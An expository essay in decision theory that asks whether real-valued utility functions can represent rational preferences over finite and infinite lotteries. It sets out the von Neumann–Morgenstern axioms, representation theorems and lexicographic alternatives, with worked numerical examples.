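# Whether real-valued utility can represent rational preferences over infinite lotteries

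## Lotteries, preference axioms and three senses of representation

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for better options. The options here are lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between lottery P, which pays $100 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.7, and lottery Q, which pays $100 or $300 with probability 0.5 each. Q pays more on average ($200 against $170), but an agent who dislikes the even chance of getting only $100 may still choose P. A utility function for that agent gives P the higher number.

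A single choice between two lotteries is easy to record, but the agent could face infinitely many other pairs, including lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. Whether one real number per lottery can record all of those choices depends on the agent's preferences and on what we require of the numbers beyond putting the lotteries in the right order.

### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery assigns outcomes probabilities that sum to 1. It is finite if finitely many outcomes have positive probability, as with P and Q. It is infinite if the outcomes with positive probability form an endless list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For example, someone tosses a fair coin until the first head appears and awards prize xₙ if that happens on toss n. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1.

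The prizes can themselves be lotteries. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B gives lottery A with probability p and lottery B otherwise. Decision theorists treat it as a single lottery whose probabilities are the weighted averages of those in A and B. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, calculates that 0.1P + 0.9Q, using the P and Q above, pays $100 with probability 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45. Collapsing two stages into one is a substantive step. Fishburn remarks that the two versions have the same probabilities but may feel different, since somebody might enjoy the extra suspense of two stages.

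A preference ordering ranks lotteries from worse to better, with ties allowed. It is complete (the agent can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). These assumptions can be questioned. Fishburn imagines someone who prefers $36 to $35 but has no preference between either sum and an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that person's ties are not transitive. Most of the debate over real-valued utility assumes completeness and transitivity, and is about how the ordering behaves when lotteries are mixed.

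### Four conditions on mixtures

*Independence* means that A is better than B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is better than pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every positive p. (We exclude p = 0 because both mixtures would then be C.) If the agent prefers P to Q, for instance, it must also prefer a 10% chance of P to a 10% chance of Q when the other 90% brings nothing in either case. In the usual defence, a biased coin first decides whether the agent gets C or the lottery it chose. If the agent gets C, its choice made no difference, so only the comparison of A with B should matter.

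People do violate the independence axiom. In an example from Maurice Allais that Fishburn discusses, a person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. It is not unusual to take the certain money in the first case and the larger prize in the second. Let T be the lottery that pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In both cases, the options differ only in whether they offer an 11% chance of $500,000 or an 11% chance of T. The remaining 89% brings $500,000 under both options in the first case and nothing under both in the second. Given independence, the first choice therefore implies a preference for $500,000 over T, and the second implies the opposite. Allais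 took this as evidence against the axiom. The statistician Leonard Savage thought that many people would want to revise their choices once they saw the inconsistency.

*Betweenness* is weaker than independence. If A is better than B, every proper mixture of the two is worse than A and better than B, and if A and B are equally good, every mixture of them is as good as either. An agent who prefers P to Q must then rank the half-and-half mixture ($100 with probability 0.4, $200 with 0.35, $300 with 0.25) strictly between them. Betweenness follows from independence. If C is B, independence implies that pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B, which is just B. If C is A, it implies that pA + (1 − p)A, which is just A, is better than pB + (1 − p)A.

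The implication does not run backwards. Take three outcomes a, b and c, write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for their probabilities, and score each lottery by the fraction

(p(b) + 1.5p(c)) / (p(a) + p(b) + 3p(c)).

When two lotteries are mixed, the mixture's numerator is the average of their numerators and its denominator is the average of their denominators, so its score lies between theirs and betweenness holds. The outcome c and an even chance of a or b both score 0.5, but mixing each half-and-half with b gives scores of 0.625 and 0.75 respectively. This turns a tie into a strict preference, which independence forbids. Any condition that, like betweenness, is implied by independence but does not imply it counts as a form of weak independence.

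The *Archimedean axiom* concerns three lotteries, with A better than B and B better than C. It requires that some mixture of A and C be better than B and another be worse. In Fishburn's test case, A is $2, B is $1 and C is execution. The agent can take $1 outright or accept a gamble that pays $2 unless n coin tosses all land heads, in which case the agent is executed. With 100 tosses, the chance of execution is about 1 in 1.27 × 10³⁰. An agent who prefers the sure dollar however large n becomes violates the axiom, because it won't accept any probability of execution, however small, for an extra dollar. Defenders of the axiom point out that people risk death for small gains when they cross streets and drive cars. This is decent evidence of how people behave, but it leaves open whether they would be irrational to do otherwise.

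*Mixture continuity* is the condition that the rank of a mixture of two lotteries, relative to any third lottery, does not jump as the probabilities in the mixture vary. If 0.7A + 0.3C is better than B, and 0.5A + 0.5C is worse than B, then some mixture with a weight on A between 0.5 and 0.7 ties with B. Formally, the values of p for which pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as B form a closed set (one that includes its limit points), and so do the values for which it is at most as good. Given independence, the Archimedean axiom implies mixture continuity, since Fishburn proves that if A is better than B and B is better than C, exactly one mixture of A and C ties with B. Without independence, that argument fails and mixture continuity must be assumed separately.

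### Order, linear and expected-utility representation

An *order representation* is a real-valued function on lotteries that gives one lottery a higher value than another exactly when the first is better. Only the order of the values matters, not the distances between them, so if V is an order representation, V³ is too.

Whether an order representation exists depends partly on how many options there are to rank. A set is countable if it is finite or if one can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on, so that each member appears at some finite place. The whole numbers and the fractions are countable, but the set of real numbers between 0 and 1 is uncountable, meaning not countable. Given any list of these numbers, one can write down a decimal made of 4s and 5s whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth number listed, and that decimal is missing from the list. The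 outcomes that have positive probability in a lottery are countable, because for each n at most n of them can have a probability of 1/n or more. But even with only two outcomes there is a different lottery for every probability p between 0 and 1, so the set of lotteries is uncountable.

Every complete and transitive ordering of a countable set has an order representation. Fishburn proves this by listing the options and assigning each a number in turn. The first option gets 0, and each later one gets a number above, below or between those already assigned, as its rank requires, or the same number as an earlier option it ties with. A suitable number is always available, because only finitely many are in use at each step and there is a fraction between any two of them. This method does not work for uncountably many options, and sometimes no order representation exists. Some orderings would need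 uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of the real line, but the line cannot hold that many, because each interval contains a fraction and there are only countably many fractions. The standard example is lexicographic orderings, which use a second criterion only to break exact ties on the first.

A *linear representation* is an order representation whose value for a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts: V(pA + (1 − p)B) = pV(A) + (1 − p)V(B). Average dollar payoff has this averaging property. It is 170 for P, 200 for Q, and 0.1 × 170 + 0.9 × 200 = 197 for Fishburn's mixture of the two. In a linear representation, the distances between values matter as well as their order, because they determine which mixtures tie.

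An ordering can have an order representation but no linear one. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a parent who does not mind whether her son or her daughter gets a free car but would rather toss a fair coin for it. Let p be the son's chance of getting the car, and suppose she ranks lotteries by p(1 − p). This function is an order representation of her preferences, with value 0 when either child is certain to get the car and 0.25 for the fair toss. A linear representation would have to give the two certain outcomes the same value, since they tie, and would then give the coin toss that value too, even though she prefers it. The post suggests redescribing the outcomes, so that "son gets the car after a fair toss" differs from "son gets the car". It concedes that this change undermines the theorem it is meant to save, which assumes that the agent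 does not care where the probabilities come from.

An *expected-utility representation* is a linear representation V whose value for every lottery, finite or infinite, is the expected utility of its outcomes, meaning the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. For finite lotteries, linearity already guarantees this. Let u(x) be the value that V gives to getting x for certain. A lottery over n outcomes is a mixture of its first outcome with a lottery over the rest, which can be split in the same way. After n − 1 such steps, linearity reduces V to the expected value of u. With an infinite lottery, the steps never end. Linearity relates the values of only two lotteries at a time, or finitely many if we apply it repeatedly, so it does not determine the value of the infinite lottery.

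An ordering can have a linear representation without having an expected-utility representation. Consider the lotteries over outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which, from some point in the list onwards, the probability of xₙ is c/2ⁿ for some constant c. These include every finite lottery, with c = 0, and the coin-tossing lottery, with c = 1. Suppose that lotteries with higher c are preferred. If A has constant a and B has constant b, the mixture pA + (1 − p)B has constant pa + (1 − p)b, so c is a linear representation, and independence and the Archimedean axiom both hold. But every outcome has c = 0, so an expected-utility representation would have to give all outcomes the same utility. Every lottery would then have the same expected utility, although the ordering ranks the coin-tossing lottery above each of its prizes. The LessWrong post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible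 outcomes* obtains an ordering of this sort on the set of all infinite lotteries by using the axiom of choice, which lets one select a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for doing so.

I find it hard to read far into debates about utility without meeting someone who runs these senses together.

 

The claim that every rational agent "has a utility function" may mean only that numbers can record the agent's ranking, or it may mean that the agent maximises expected utility over all lotteries. An ordering with no expected-utility representation refutes only the second claim. Much of the disagreement about real-valued utility comes from confusing the two, which the best-known theorem in the field makes easy to do.

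### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. Fishburn's version covers all finite lotteries over a set of outcomes of any size. A ranking of these lotteries is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom if and only if there is a real-valued function u on outcomes such that lottery A is better than lottery B exactly when the expected value of u is higher under A than under B. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that another function v represents the same ranking in the same way exactly when v = au + b for some positive number a and number b. The proof constructs u by finding which mixtures of reference lotteries tie with each outcome.

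The result is not in doubt. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves it in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every inference. Parsert's *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem* also gives a machine-checked treatment, which states independence in the same two-way form as above, for every positive p.

Versions of the theorem differ in what they require to be finite. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, starts from a finite set of prizes, which guarantees a best and a worst prize to measure the others against. Fishburn allows infinitely many outcomes, but each lottery may use only finitely many of them. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) also states the theorem for "simple" probability measures, that is, finite lotteries, and adds that the theorem needs no notion of closeness between outcomes. *Capital Games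 and Growth Equilibria* (2025) defines a lottery as a discrete probability distribution over a set, which on the usual reading includes infinite lotteries, and then states the theorem for lotteries in general. The ordering by c above is a counterexample to that broader reading, at least on the lotteries for which c exists, because it satisfies all the axioms but no expected utility matches it. Fishburn treats infinite lotteries in a separate chapter, with additional axioms.

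### Three views and where they part

Some theorists think real-valued utility is enough to represent rational preferences over infinite lotteries. They accept independence and the Archimedean axiom as requirements on rational preference, and they look for a reasonable further axiom that extends expected utility to these lotteries.

Others think that rational preference needs a richer scale than the real numbers, and they usually object to the Archimedean axiom. *VNM expected utility theory* counts it as the theory's biggest shortcoming. The axiom implies that someone who prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small probability of immortality to get the green pair, but according to the post, there is no reason a rational person must be. One alternative, which Melvin Hausner developed in the 1950s, ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities in order of priority.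 Another uses a single utility with values from a larger number system. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) proves a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with surreal numbers, which include the reals along with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities.

The remaining view is that independence is the axiom at fault. *Multiattribute Nonlinear Utility Theory* builds on theories by Chew and MacCrimmon and by Fishburn that weaken independence, and Fishburn's also drops transitivity. Scott Garrabrant, who writes on the AI Alignment Forum, says that he now rejects independence and is trying out weaker versions. An agent whose preferences satisfy only a weaker version can still have a real-valued utility. The fraction used to score lotteries over a, b and c is an order representation, and so is the parent's p(1 − p). But without independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no longer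 guarantees an order representation, and some orderings that satisfy betweenness and mixture continuity have none.

These views differ on four points. The first is whether a condition that is compelling for mixtures of two lotteries remains so for mixtures of countably many, and whether an agent's utilities for finite lotteries determine its preferences over infinite ones. The second is whether the Archimedean axiom and mixture continuity are requirements of rationality or only assumptions that make the mathematics work. The third is definability, since a proof that uses the axiom of choice may show that an ordering exists without giving a way to say which of two lotteries it ranks higher. The fourth is whether any actual agent could have preferences of this kind.

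## The view that real-valued utility is enough

There are uncountably many lotteries, so anyone who thinks real numbers are enough has to explain why the lotteries should fit along the real line in order of preference. The best explanations are theorems that derive an order representation, or a linear one, from conditions on the ordering that are stated without numbers.

### Which orderings fit on the real line

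An ordering has an order representation exactly when there is a countable set of options such that, whenever y is better than x, the set contains an option at least as good as x and no better than y. In *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, Varma (1989) traces the modern proof of this result to a theorem of Georg Cantor on ordered sets. He traces the usual proof that the utility can be continuous to a theorem of Gerard Debreu.

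If there are only countably many options, the options themselves can serve as the countable set that separates them, and Fishburn's method gives each a number by placing them on the line one at a time. The first option gets 0. After that, an option that is the best so far gets its place in the list as its number, and one that is the worst so far gets minus its place. If the list begins with $100, $300, $0 and $200, the first three get 0, 2 and −3, and $200 gets a fraction between 0 and 2. Any two options end up in the correct order because the method puts the later one on the correct side of the earlier one and never revises a number.

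In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean asks students why this proof doesn't work for an uncountable set. It fails because no list contains all the options, so the proof never reaches some of them. A countable separating set solves this problem. Let its members be z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Give an option x a score of 2/2ⁿ for each zₙ that is worse than x, 1/2ⁿ for each zₙ that ties with x, and nothing for the rest. Let V(x) be the total, which is never more than 2. If y is better than x, then y scores at least as much as x on every zₙ, and strictly more on the zₙ that separates them. If that zₙ ties with x, then y gets 2/2ⁿ and x gets 1/2ⁿ. If it is better than x, then x gets nothing and y gets at least 1/2ⁿ. So V(y) is greater than V(x), and options that tie have the same total.

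For the converse, suppose that an order representation V exists. For each interval of the real line with fractions as endpoints, pick one option whose value lies inside it, if there is one. There are countably many such intervals, so this yields countably many options, and they separate any x and y that have a third option strictly between them. Each remaining pair has no option strictly between x and y, so it leaves a gap on the line between V(x) and V(y). These gaps do not overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many. Adding one option from the lower edge of each gap completes the separating set.

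Fishburn gives an ordering of the numbers from −1 to 1 that fails this test, and the example carries over to lotteries with two outcomes. An agent who dislikes uncertainty above all might rank lotteries by how far the probability p of the better outcome is from 1/2, breaking ties in favour of higher p. No lottery then ranks between those with p = 0.3 and p = 0.7, or between any other pair symmetric about 1/2. A separating set would need a member of each pair, and there are uncountably many pairs.

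The criterion determines which orderings real-valued utility can represent, but Fishburn admits that it has no simple, intuitive interpretation, and hardly anybody would propose it as a principle of rationality. Defenders of real-valued utility therefore need conditions that are plausible in their own right and guarantee a separating set.

### Measuring utility with mixtures

Independence and the Archimedean axiom are conditions of this sort, and together they yield a linear representation. The proof shows how to measure utility, a procedure that *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges* (O’Callaghan 2016) compares to measuring temperature. Two lotteries G and H, with G better than H, are given utilities 1 and 0. If no lottery is better than any other, they all get 0. The utility of a lottery B that ranks between G and H is the probability p at which pG + (1 − p)H ties with B.

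Take the agent who had to choose between P ($100 with probability 0.3, $200 with probability 0.7) and Q ($100 or $300 with probability 0.5 each). Let G be $300 for certain, with utility 1, and H be $100 for certain, with utility 0. Suppose the agent is indifferent between $200 and a lottery that pays $300 with probability 0.8 and $100 otherwise, so $200 has utility 0.8. Replacing the $200 in P with that lottery gives a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of $300 and a 0.44 chance of $100. P therefore has utility 0.56 and Q has utility 0.5, so the agent prefers P even though Q pays more on average. Another agent might be indifferent between $200 and a lottery that pays $300 with probability 0.6 and $100 otherwise. For that agent, P has utility 0.42, so Q is better.

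The recipe relies on a higher weight on G always being an improvement, which follows from independence. Any mixture M = pG + (1 − p)H with positive p is better than H. For a smaller positive weight q, the mixture qG + (1 − q)H is the same lottery as (q/p)M + (1 − q/p)H. This replaces part of M with the worse lottery H, so by independence it is worse than M. Mixtures with different weights therefore never tie with each other, and by transitivity at most one of them ties with B.

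We also need a weight at which the mixture ties with B. Since the ordering is complete, every weight gives a mixture that is at least as good as B, at most as good as B, or both. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) uses mixture continuity to show that the set of weights of each kind is closed. Two non-empty closed sets can't cover an interval without overlapping, and any weight in the overlap gives a tie.

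Fishburn gets the same result from the Archimedean axiom. Let t be the cut-off between weights on G that are too low and weights that are too high. If the mixture at t were better than B, mixing in a little H would leave it better than B but lower the weight on G below t. If it were worse than B, mixing in a little G would leave it worse than B but raise the weight above t. Both contradict the choice of t, so the mixture at t ties with B.

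Independence also justifies the swap in the example. If B and C each tie with a mixture of G and H, replacing them with those mixtures leaves λB + (1 − λ)C exactly as good as before. The resulting two-stage lottery reduces to a single mixture of G and H, with a weight of λu(B) + (1 − λ)u(C) on G. The utility of λB + (1 − λ)C is therefore the weighted average of the utilities of B and C, as a linear representation requires.

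For a lottery better than G or worse than H, the agent instead compares G or H with a gamble that includes that lottery. If the agent is indifferent between $300 and a 40% chance of $1,000 with $100 otherwise, then 1 = 0.4u($1,000), so $1,000 has utility 2.5. If it is indifferent between $100 and a 20% chance of $300 with nothing otherwise, then 0 = 0.2 + 0.8u($0), so $0 has utility −0.25. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* uses equations like these to prove that the utilities of two lotteries determine the whole scale. Denti builds a separate scale for every range of lotteries that includes G and H, and shows that any two of these scales agree where they overlap. None of this puts an upper limit on utility, which matters for infinite lotteries.

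I. N. Herstein and John Milnor showed in 1953 that much weaker axioms are enough. Their axioms, which Qin and Shubik (2015) restate, are a complete and transitive ordering, mixture continuity, and a very weak form of independence, which requires only that if A ties with B, then an even mixture of A and C ties with an even mixture of B and C. Repeated halving extends this to every weight of the form k/2ⁿ, and continuity extends it to the weights in between. Deriving strict preferences from an axiom about ties takes more work, and Denti describes the proof from this axiom as much harder than the one above.

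Herstein and Milnor also dropped the assumption that the options are finite lotteries. They need only an operation of mixing that obeys three rules, which Fishburn lists: a mixture with all its weight on A is A, the order of the parts makes no difference, and a mixture of a mixture collapses into a single one. Infinite lotteries obey these rules too. So any ordering of infinite lotteries that satisfies independence and the Archimedean axiom has a linear representation. This is a strong result for the view that real numbers are enough, although the value it gives to an infinite lottery need not be the expected utility of the outcomes. (The ordering by the constant c, in the previous section, has a linear representation of this kind.)

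O'Callaghan objects that the agent may not have preferences over all these mixtures. There may be no natural path of mixtures from a crisp apple to a tangy orange, and the agent and the theorist may have different lotteries in mind. If some mixtures are missing, preferences can satisfy the Herstein–Milnor axioms wherever mixtures exist and still have no utility function. This is a good reason to doubt that a real person's utility can always be measured this way. It threatens the theorem less when applied to lotteries, because any two lotteries have mixtures by definition, and the agent's ordering is complete by assumption.

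### Utility without independence

With finitely many outcomes, preferences that violate independence can still be represented by real numbers. Inoue (2008), in *A utility representation theorem with weaker continuity condition*, proves that any complete, transitive and mixture-continuous ordering of a finite-dimensional convex set (one that contains every mixture of its members) has an order representation. The lotteries over finitely many outcomes form such a set. For example, those over three outcomes form a triangle whose corners are the outcomes, and those over four form a solid pyramid.

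The agent who dislikes uncertainty violates the condition. This agent ranks the lottery below the one with p = 0.3 as p rises towards 0.7, but above it when p reaches 0.7.

Fishburn notes that replacing mixture continuity with the Archimedean axiom would not be enough. A rather artificial ordering of two-outcome lotteries shows why. Suppose the probability p is written as a decimal that doesn't end in an endless run of 9s. If there is a last 9, let d be the digit right after it and let r be the decimal made of all the later digits. If there is no last 9, let d and r be 0. Lotteries are ranked by r, with ties broken by d. Every interval of probabilities, however short, contains every combination of r and d, since any opening digits can be followed by a 9 and then by any digits from 0 to 8. So if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixtures of A and C tie with A and others tie with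 C, and the Archimedean axiom holds. But for each r, nothing ranks between the lotteries with d = 0 and those with d = 1. There are uncountably many values of r, so no countable set separates the lotteries.

Mixture continuity is itself weaker than the usual notion of continuity, because it restricts the ordering only along straight lines. Inoue's example is the function

f(x, y) = 2x²y / (x⁴ + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0.

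The function f tends to 0 as one approaches the origin along any straight line, but it equals 1 everywhere on the curve y = x² except at the origin. An ordering by f is therefore mixture continuous but not continuous, so older theorems that assume full continuity do not apply to it. One drawback of assuming only mixture continuity is that an agent may have no best option, even in a closed and bounded set.

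#### Why the ordering is countably bounded

The main step in Inoue's proof is to show that the ordering is countably bounded, meaning that some countable set contains, for every lottery, a member at least as good and a member at least as bad. Inoue proves this by induction on the number of dimensions. The proof only needs to find the upper bounds, since the argument for lower bounds is symmetric.

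With two outcomes, the lotteries form a line segment. Mixture continuity guarantees a best point on it, much as a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, and that point bounds the rest from above. (Inoue covers intervals without endpoints by cutting them into countably many closed ones.)

With three outcomes a, b and c, the lotteries form a triangle, which can be sliced along the lines where the probability of a is rational. There are countably many slices, each with a best point. Let Y be the set of these best points, and suppose that no countable set bounds the ordering from above. Then some lottery D is better than everything in Y. Some lottery E must also be better than D, because otherwise D alone would bound the ordering.

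Now choose a lottery W that assigns a different probability to a than E does, and move in a straight line from E towards W. By mixture continuity, the lotteries on the first stretch of this line are still better than D. Since p(a) changes steadily along the line, it must equal a fraction at one of these lotteries. That lottery lies in one of the slices, and the best point of the slice, which is in Y, is at least as good. So a member of Y is better than D, which contradicts the choice of D.

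With four outcomes, the slices are triangles, which have countable bounds by the previous step. The same argument then gives countable bounds for the whole pyramid, and repeating it extends the result to any finite number of outcomes.

#### From bounds to a utility function

Given countable bounds, Inoue builds the utility function out of line segments. Take one lottery from the upper bounds and one from the lower bounds, and consider the segment of mixtures between them. The mixtures whose weights are fractions separate all the others on this segment. If y is better than x, the points at least as good as y form a closed set, and so do the points at most as good as x. Two non-empty closed sets with no point in common cannot cover a segment, so some stretch of it remains, and that stretch includes a point with a fractional weight. By the order criterion, the segment has an order representation.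 (Inoue relies here on a 1941 theorem of Samuel Eilenberg, which also makes the utility continuous.)

Any other lottery that ranks between the best and worst points on the segment ties with one of its points, again by mixture continuity, and gets the same number as that point. If another upper bound is better than everything covered so far, the segment from it down to the covered range extends the numbering upward. Lower bounds work in the same way. Because the bounds form a countable list, every lottery gets a number after finitely many steps.

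The theorem's proof assumes finitely many dimensions only to establish countable bounds, so we can extend the theorem to all finite lotteries over countably many outcomes. For each n, the lotteries that use only the first n outcomes form a finite-dimensional convex set, with a countable set of bounds Fₙ. Every finite lottery belongs to one of these convex sets, so the union of the sets Fₙ bounds all the finite lotteries, and a countable union of countable sets is countable. The construction from segments then works as before. An agent with mixture-continuous preferences over these lotteries therefore has a real-valued utility even without independence. The argument does not cover infinite lotteries, because none of the convex sets contains one.

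### Countable bounds and infinite lotteries

In *Some results on the existence of utility functions on path connected spaces*, Paulo Monteiro (1987) proves that if an unbroken path joins any two points of a space, a continuous ordering on that space has a continuous utility function exactly when the ordering is countably bounded. The theorem applies to any convex set of lotteries, including infinite ones, because the mixtures of two lotteries form a path between them.

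One direction holds for any ordering. If an ordering lacks countable bounds, it has no real-valued utility, not even a discontinuous one. This is because, if V is an order representation, we can choose a sequence of lotteries whose values climb towards the least upper bound of V, including a lottery that reaches it if there is one. No lottery is better than every member of this sequence. Similarly, we can choose a second sequence whose values fall towards the greatest lower bound, so that no lottery is worse than every member. Together, the two sequences give the ordering countable bounds.

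The other direction is surprising because countable boundedness looks much weaker than the existence of a countable separating set. It requires a countable set to reach the top and bottom of the ordering, but places no condition on the middle. Continuity and the paths fill in the middle, as they did in Inoue's construction. That construction needed only straight segments, countable bounds, and mixture continuity rather than full continuity, so it works for any convex set of lotteries, including the set of all infinite lotteries.

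Monteiro notes as a corollary that a continuous ordering with a best and a worst point always has a utility function, since those two points are all the bounds it needs. This covers any agent with continuous preferences that has a best and a worst lottery. Many other agents need more bounds, but a countable list is enough. For example, if an agent always wants more money and ranks finite lotteries by average payoff, the sure sums of $1, $2, $3 and so on bound all those lotteries from above. The agent might rank a lottery that pays $2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive integer n, above every sure sum, but the list can then include that lottery too.

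A defender of real-valued utility therefore has to exclude only one kind of mixture-continuous ordering. In an ordering of this kind, for any countable list of lotteries, even an infinite one, some lottery is better than everything on the list or worse than everything on it. Such orderings exist on some infinite-dimensional spaces, and Monteiro gives an example. Whether a rational agent could rank lotteries in that way is a separate question.

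### Approximating lexicographic choices

Lexicographic orderings violate mixture continuity, so these theorems don't apply to them. Defenders of real-valued utility can instead argue that these orderings make no practical difference.

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of u₁ and uses the expected value of u₂ only to break exact ties. Write U₁ and U₂ for these expected values, and suppose the agent has made a finite list of choices, each between two lotteries. Let d be the smallest non-zero difference in U₁ within any pair on the list, and let D be the largest difference in U₂ within any pair. Then an agent who maximises the expected value of u₁ + εu₂ makes all the same choices, for any positive ε smaller than d/D. Where the lotteries differ in U₁, the better one is ahead by at least d, and the second term can take away at most εD, which is less than d. Where they tie in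 U₁, the second term decides, as it should. (If D is zero, any positive ε works, and if no pair differs in U₁, there is no upper limit on ε either.)

Fishburn's execution gamble can serve as a test. The agent first minimises the probability of execution and then maximises its average payoff, counting execution as $0. Compared with the sure dollar, the $2 gamble on n coin tosses adds 1/2ⁿ to the probability of execution and 1 − 2/2ⁿ dollars to the average payoff. For n of at least 2, the approximating agent prefers the sure dollar only if ε is less than 1/(2ⁿ − 2). This limit is 1/1,022 for 10 tosses and 1/1,048,574 for 20, so an ε of 1/2,000,000 reproduces every choice up to 20 tosses.

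At 21 tosses, however, the limit falls below one in two million, and the agent with that ε takes the gamble. With a smaller ε, the agent still switches, but at a larger number of tosses. The standard reply to the approximation argument is therefore that no single ε works for all lotteries, even though every finite list of lotteries has one that works. The problem extends beyond this gamble. Suppose A is better than B on the first criterion, while C and C′ tie on the first criterion and C′ is better on the second. The lexicographic agent prefers δA + (1 − δ)C to δB + (1 − δ)C′ for every positive δ. As δ approaches zero, so does the advantage on the first criterion, but the disadvantage on the second does not, so an agent with any fixed ε will have the opposite preference once δ is small enough.

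If we only need to represent the order of preferences, real numbers can do so for more than finite lists of options. Finite lotteries over countably many outcomes form a countable set if their probabilities are rational numbers. Placing these lotteries one at a time therefore gives each a real number that preserves the order, even for the agent who will accept no extra risk of execution. For that agent, the numbers can't also obey the averaging rule, because a linear representation would imply the Archimedean axiom, which the agent's preferences violate.

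The approximation argument is convincing as a point about evidence, since nobody can show from a finite record of choices that an agent is lexicographic rather than an expected-utility maximiser with a very small ε. But the two agents follow different rules, and the difference matters for predicting their next choices. If the agent really refuses any additional risk of execution for an extra dollar, an observer who has fitted ε to its past choices will predict wrongly once someone offers a gamble with enough coin tosses.

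## The view that rational preference needs more than real numbers

An agent that won't accept any added risk of death to gain a dollar violates the Archimedean axiom. Some theorists find its preferences reasonable, so they keep independence, drop the Archimedean axiom, and measure value on a scale richer than the real numbers.

In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) describe a view on which independence is the essence of expected utility theory. They observe that continuity conditions are often technical assumptions, included so that a convenient theorem can be used. They also report a common claim that someone may rationally prefer a comfortable life to every gamble between that life plus an extra dollar and death by torture.

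### Death, life and a dollar

A simple version has three outcomes: death, life, and life plus a dollar. For any lottery over these outcomes, let s be the probability of survival, with or without the dollar, and let m be the probability of surviving with the dollar. The pair (s, m) determines the lottery. Certain death is (0, 0), life is (1, 0), and life plus a dollar is (1, 1). The agent prefers the lottery with the higher s. If the values of s are equal, it prefers the one with the higher m. It therefore ranks (0.9, 0) above (0.8999, 0.8999).

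This ordering satisfies independence. Suppose we mix A and B with the same lottery C, giving A or B a positive weight p. C contributes equally to both mixtures, so their survival probabilities differ by p times the difference between those of A and B, and likewise for their probabilities of the dollar. Multiplying by a positive p can't reverse a difference or turn it into a tie, so the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B.

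The Archimedean axiom fails. Life plus a dollar is better than life, which is better than death, so the axiom requires some mixture of life plus a dollar with death to be better than life. But a mixture with weight p on life plus a dollar has survival probability p, so it is worse than life whenever p is less than 1. It becomes better only at p = 1, so mixture continuity fails too.

It follows that the ordering has no linear representation. In fact, it has no order representation of any kind. Suppose V were one. For each survival probability s above 0, the lottery (s, s), in which the agent gets the dollar whenever it survives, is better than (s, 0), in which it never gets the dollar. So there is an interval of real numbers between V(s, 0) and V(s, s). If t is a higher survival probability than s, then (t, 0) is better than (s, s), so the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s.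 The intervals therefore don't overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other interval contains. That is impossible, because there are uncountably many survival probabilities and only countably many fractions.

The ordering has a best lottery and a worst one, so it is countably bounded, and real numbers can represent its top and bottom. They cannot represent everything in between, because each survival probability needs its own interval of utility values, and the real line cannot contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals.

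The same argument works for any ordering that satisfies independence but not the Archimedean axiom. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and no proper mixture of A and C is better than B. (If the axiom fails because no proper mixture is worse than B, we can reverse the argument.) No proper mixture can tie with B either, because putting slightly more weight on A would make it better than B. So every proper mixture is worse than B. For each q between 0 and 1, qA + (1 − q)C is better than qB + (1 − q)C by independence. For any larger weight r below 1, we can get qA + (1 − q)C by giving weight r to a mixture of A and C and the remaining weight to C. That inner mixture is worse than B, so by independence qA + (1 − q)C is worse than rB + (1 − r)C. A real-valued utility would therefore again need uncountably many intervals that don't overlap, one for each q.

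Suppose, therefore, that an ordering of all the lotteries over some outcomes satisfies independence. If it also satisfies the Archimedean axiom, it has a linear representation. Otherwise, no real-valued utility can represent it, even a nonlinear one.

### Utilities in order of priority

The obvious fix is to assign each lottery a list of numbers instead of a single number. In the example, the pair (s, m) is enough to represent the preferences.

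Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state the general result for lotteries over n outcomes. A complete and transitive ordering satisfies independence if and only if there is a list of functions u₁, u₂, …, each linear in the probabilities, such that the better of two lotteries has the higher value on the first function on which they differ. The list never needs more than n − 1 functions, so the agent in the example, with three outcomes and two levels of priority, has the maximum number of levels.

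The proof they sketch, following Fishburn, is geometric. We treat the change from one lottery to another as an arrow, and collect all the arrows, of every length, that point from a worse lottery to a better one. Independence guarantees that adding or stretching these arrows never produces the zero arrow. So there is a flat surface through the origin such that every arrow lies either on one side of it or in it. A change's distance from this surface is its effect on u₁. If any arrows lie in the surface, we look for a second surface inside the first to separate them, which yields u₂. In the example, the arrows are in a plane with survival on one axis and the dollar on the other. The first "surface" is the line of changes that leave survival unchanged, and the second step sorts the changes along that line by whether they make the dollar more likely. Each step reduces the dimension by one, so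 the procedure must stop.

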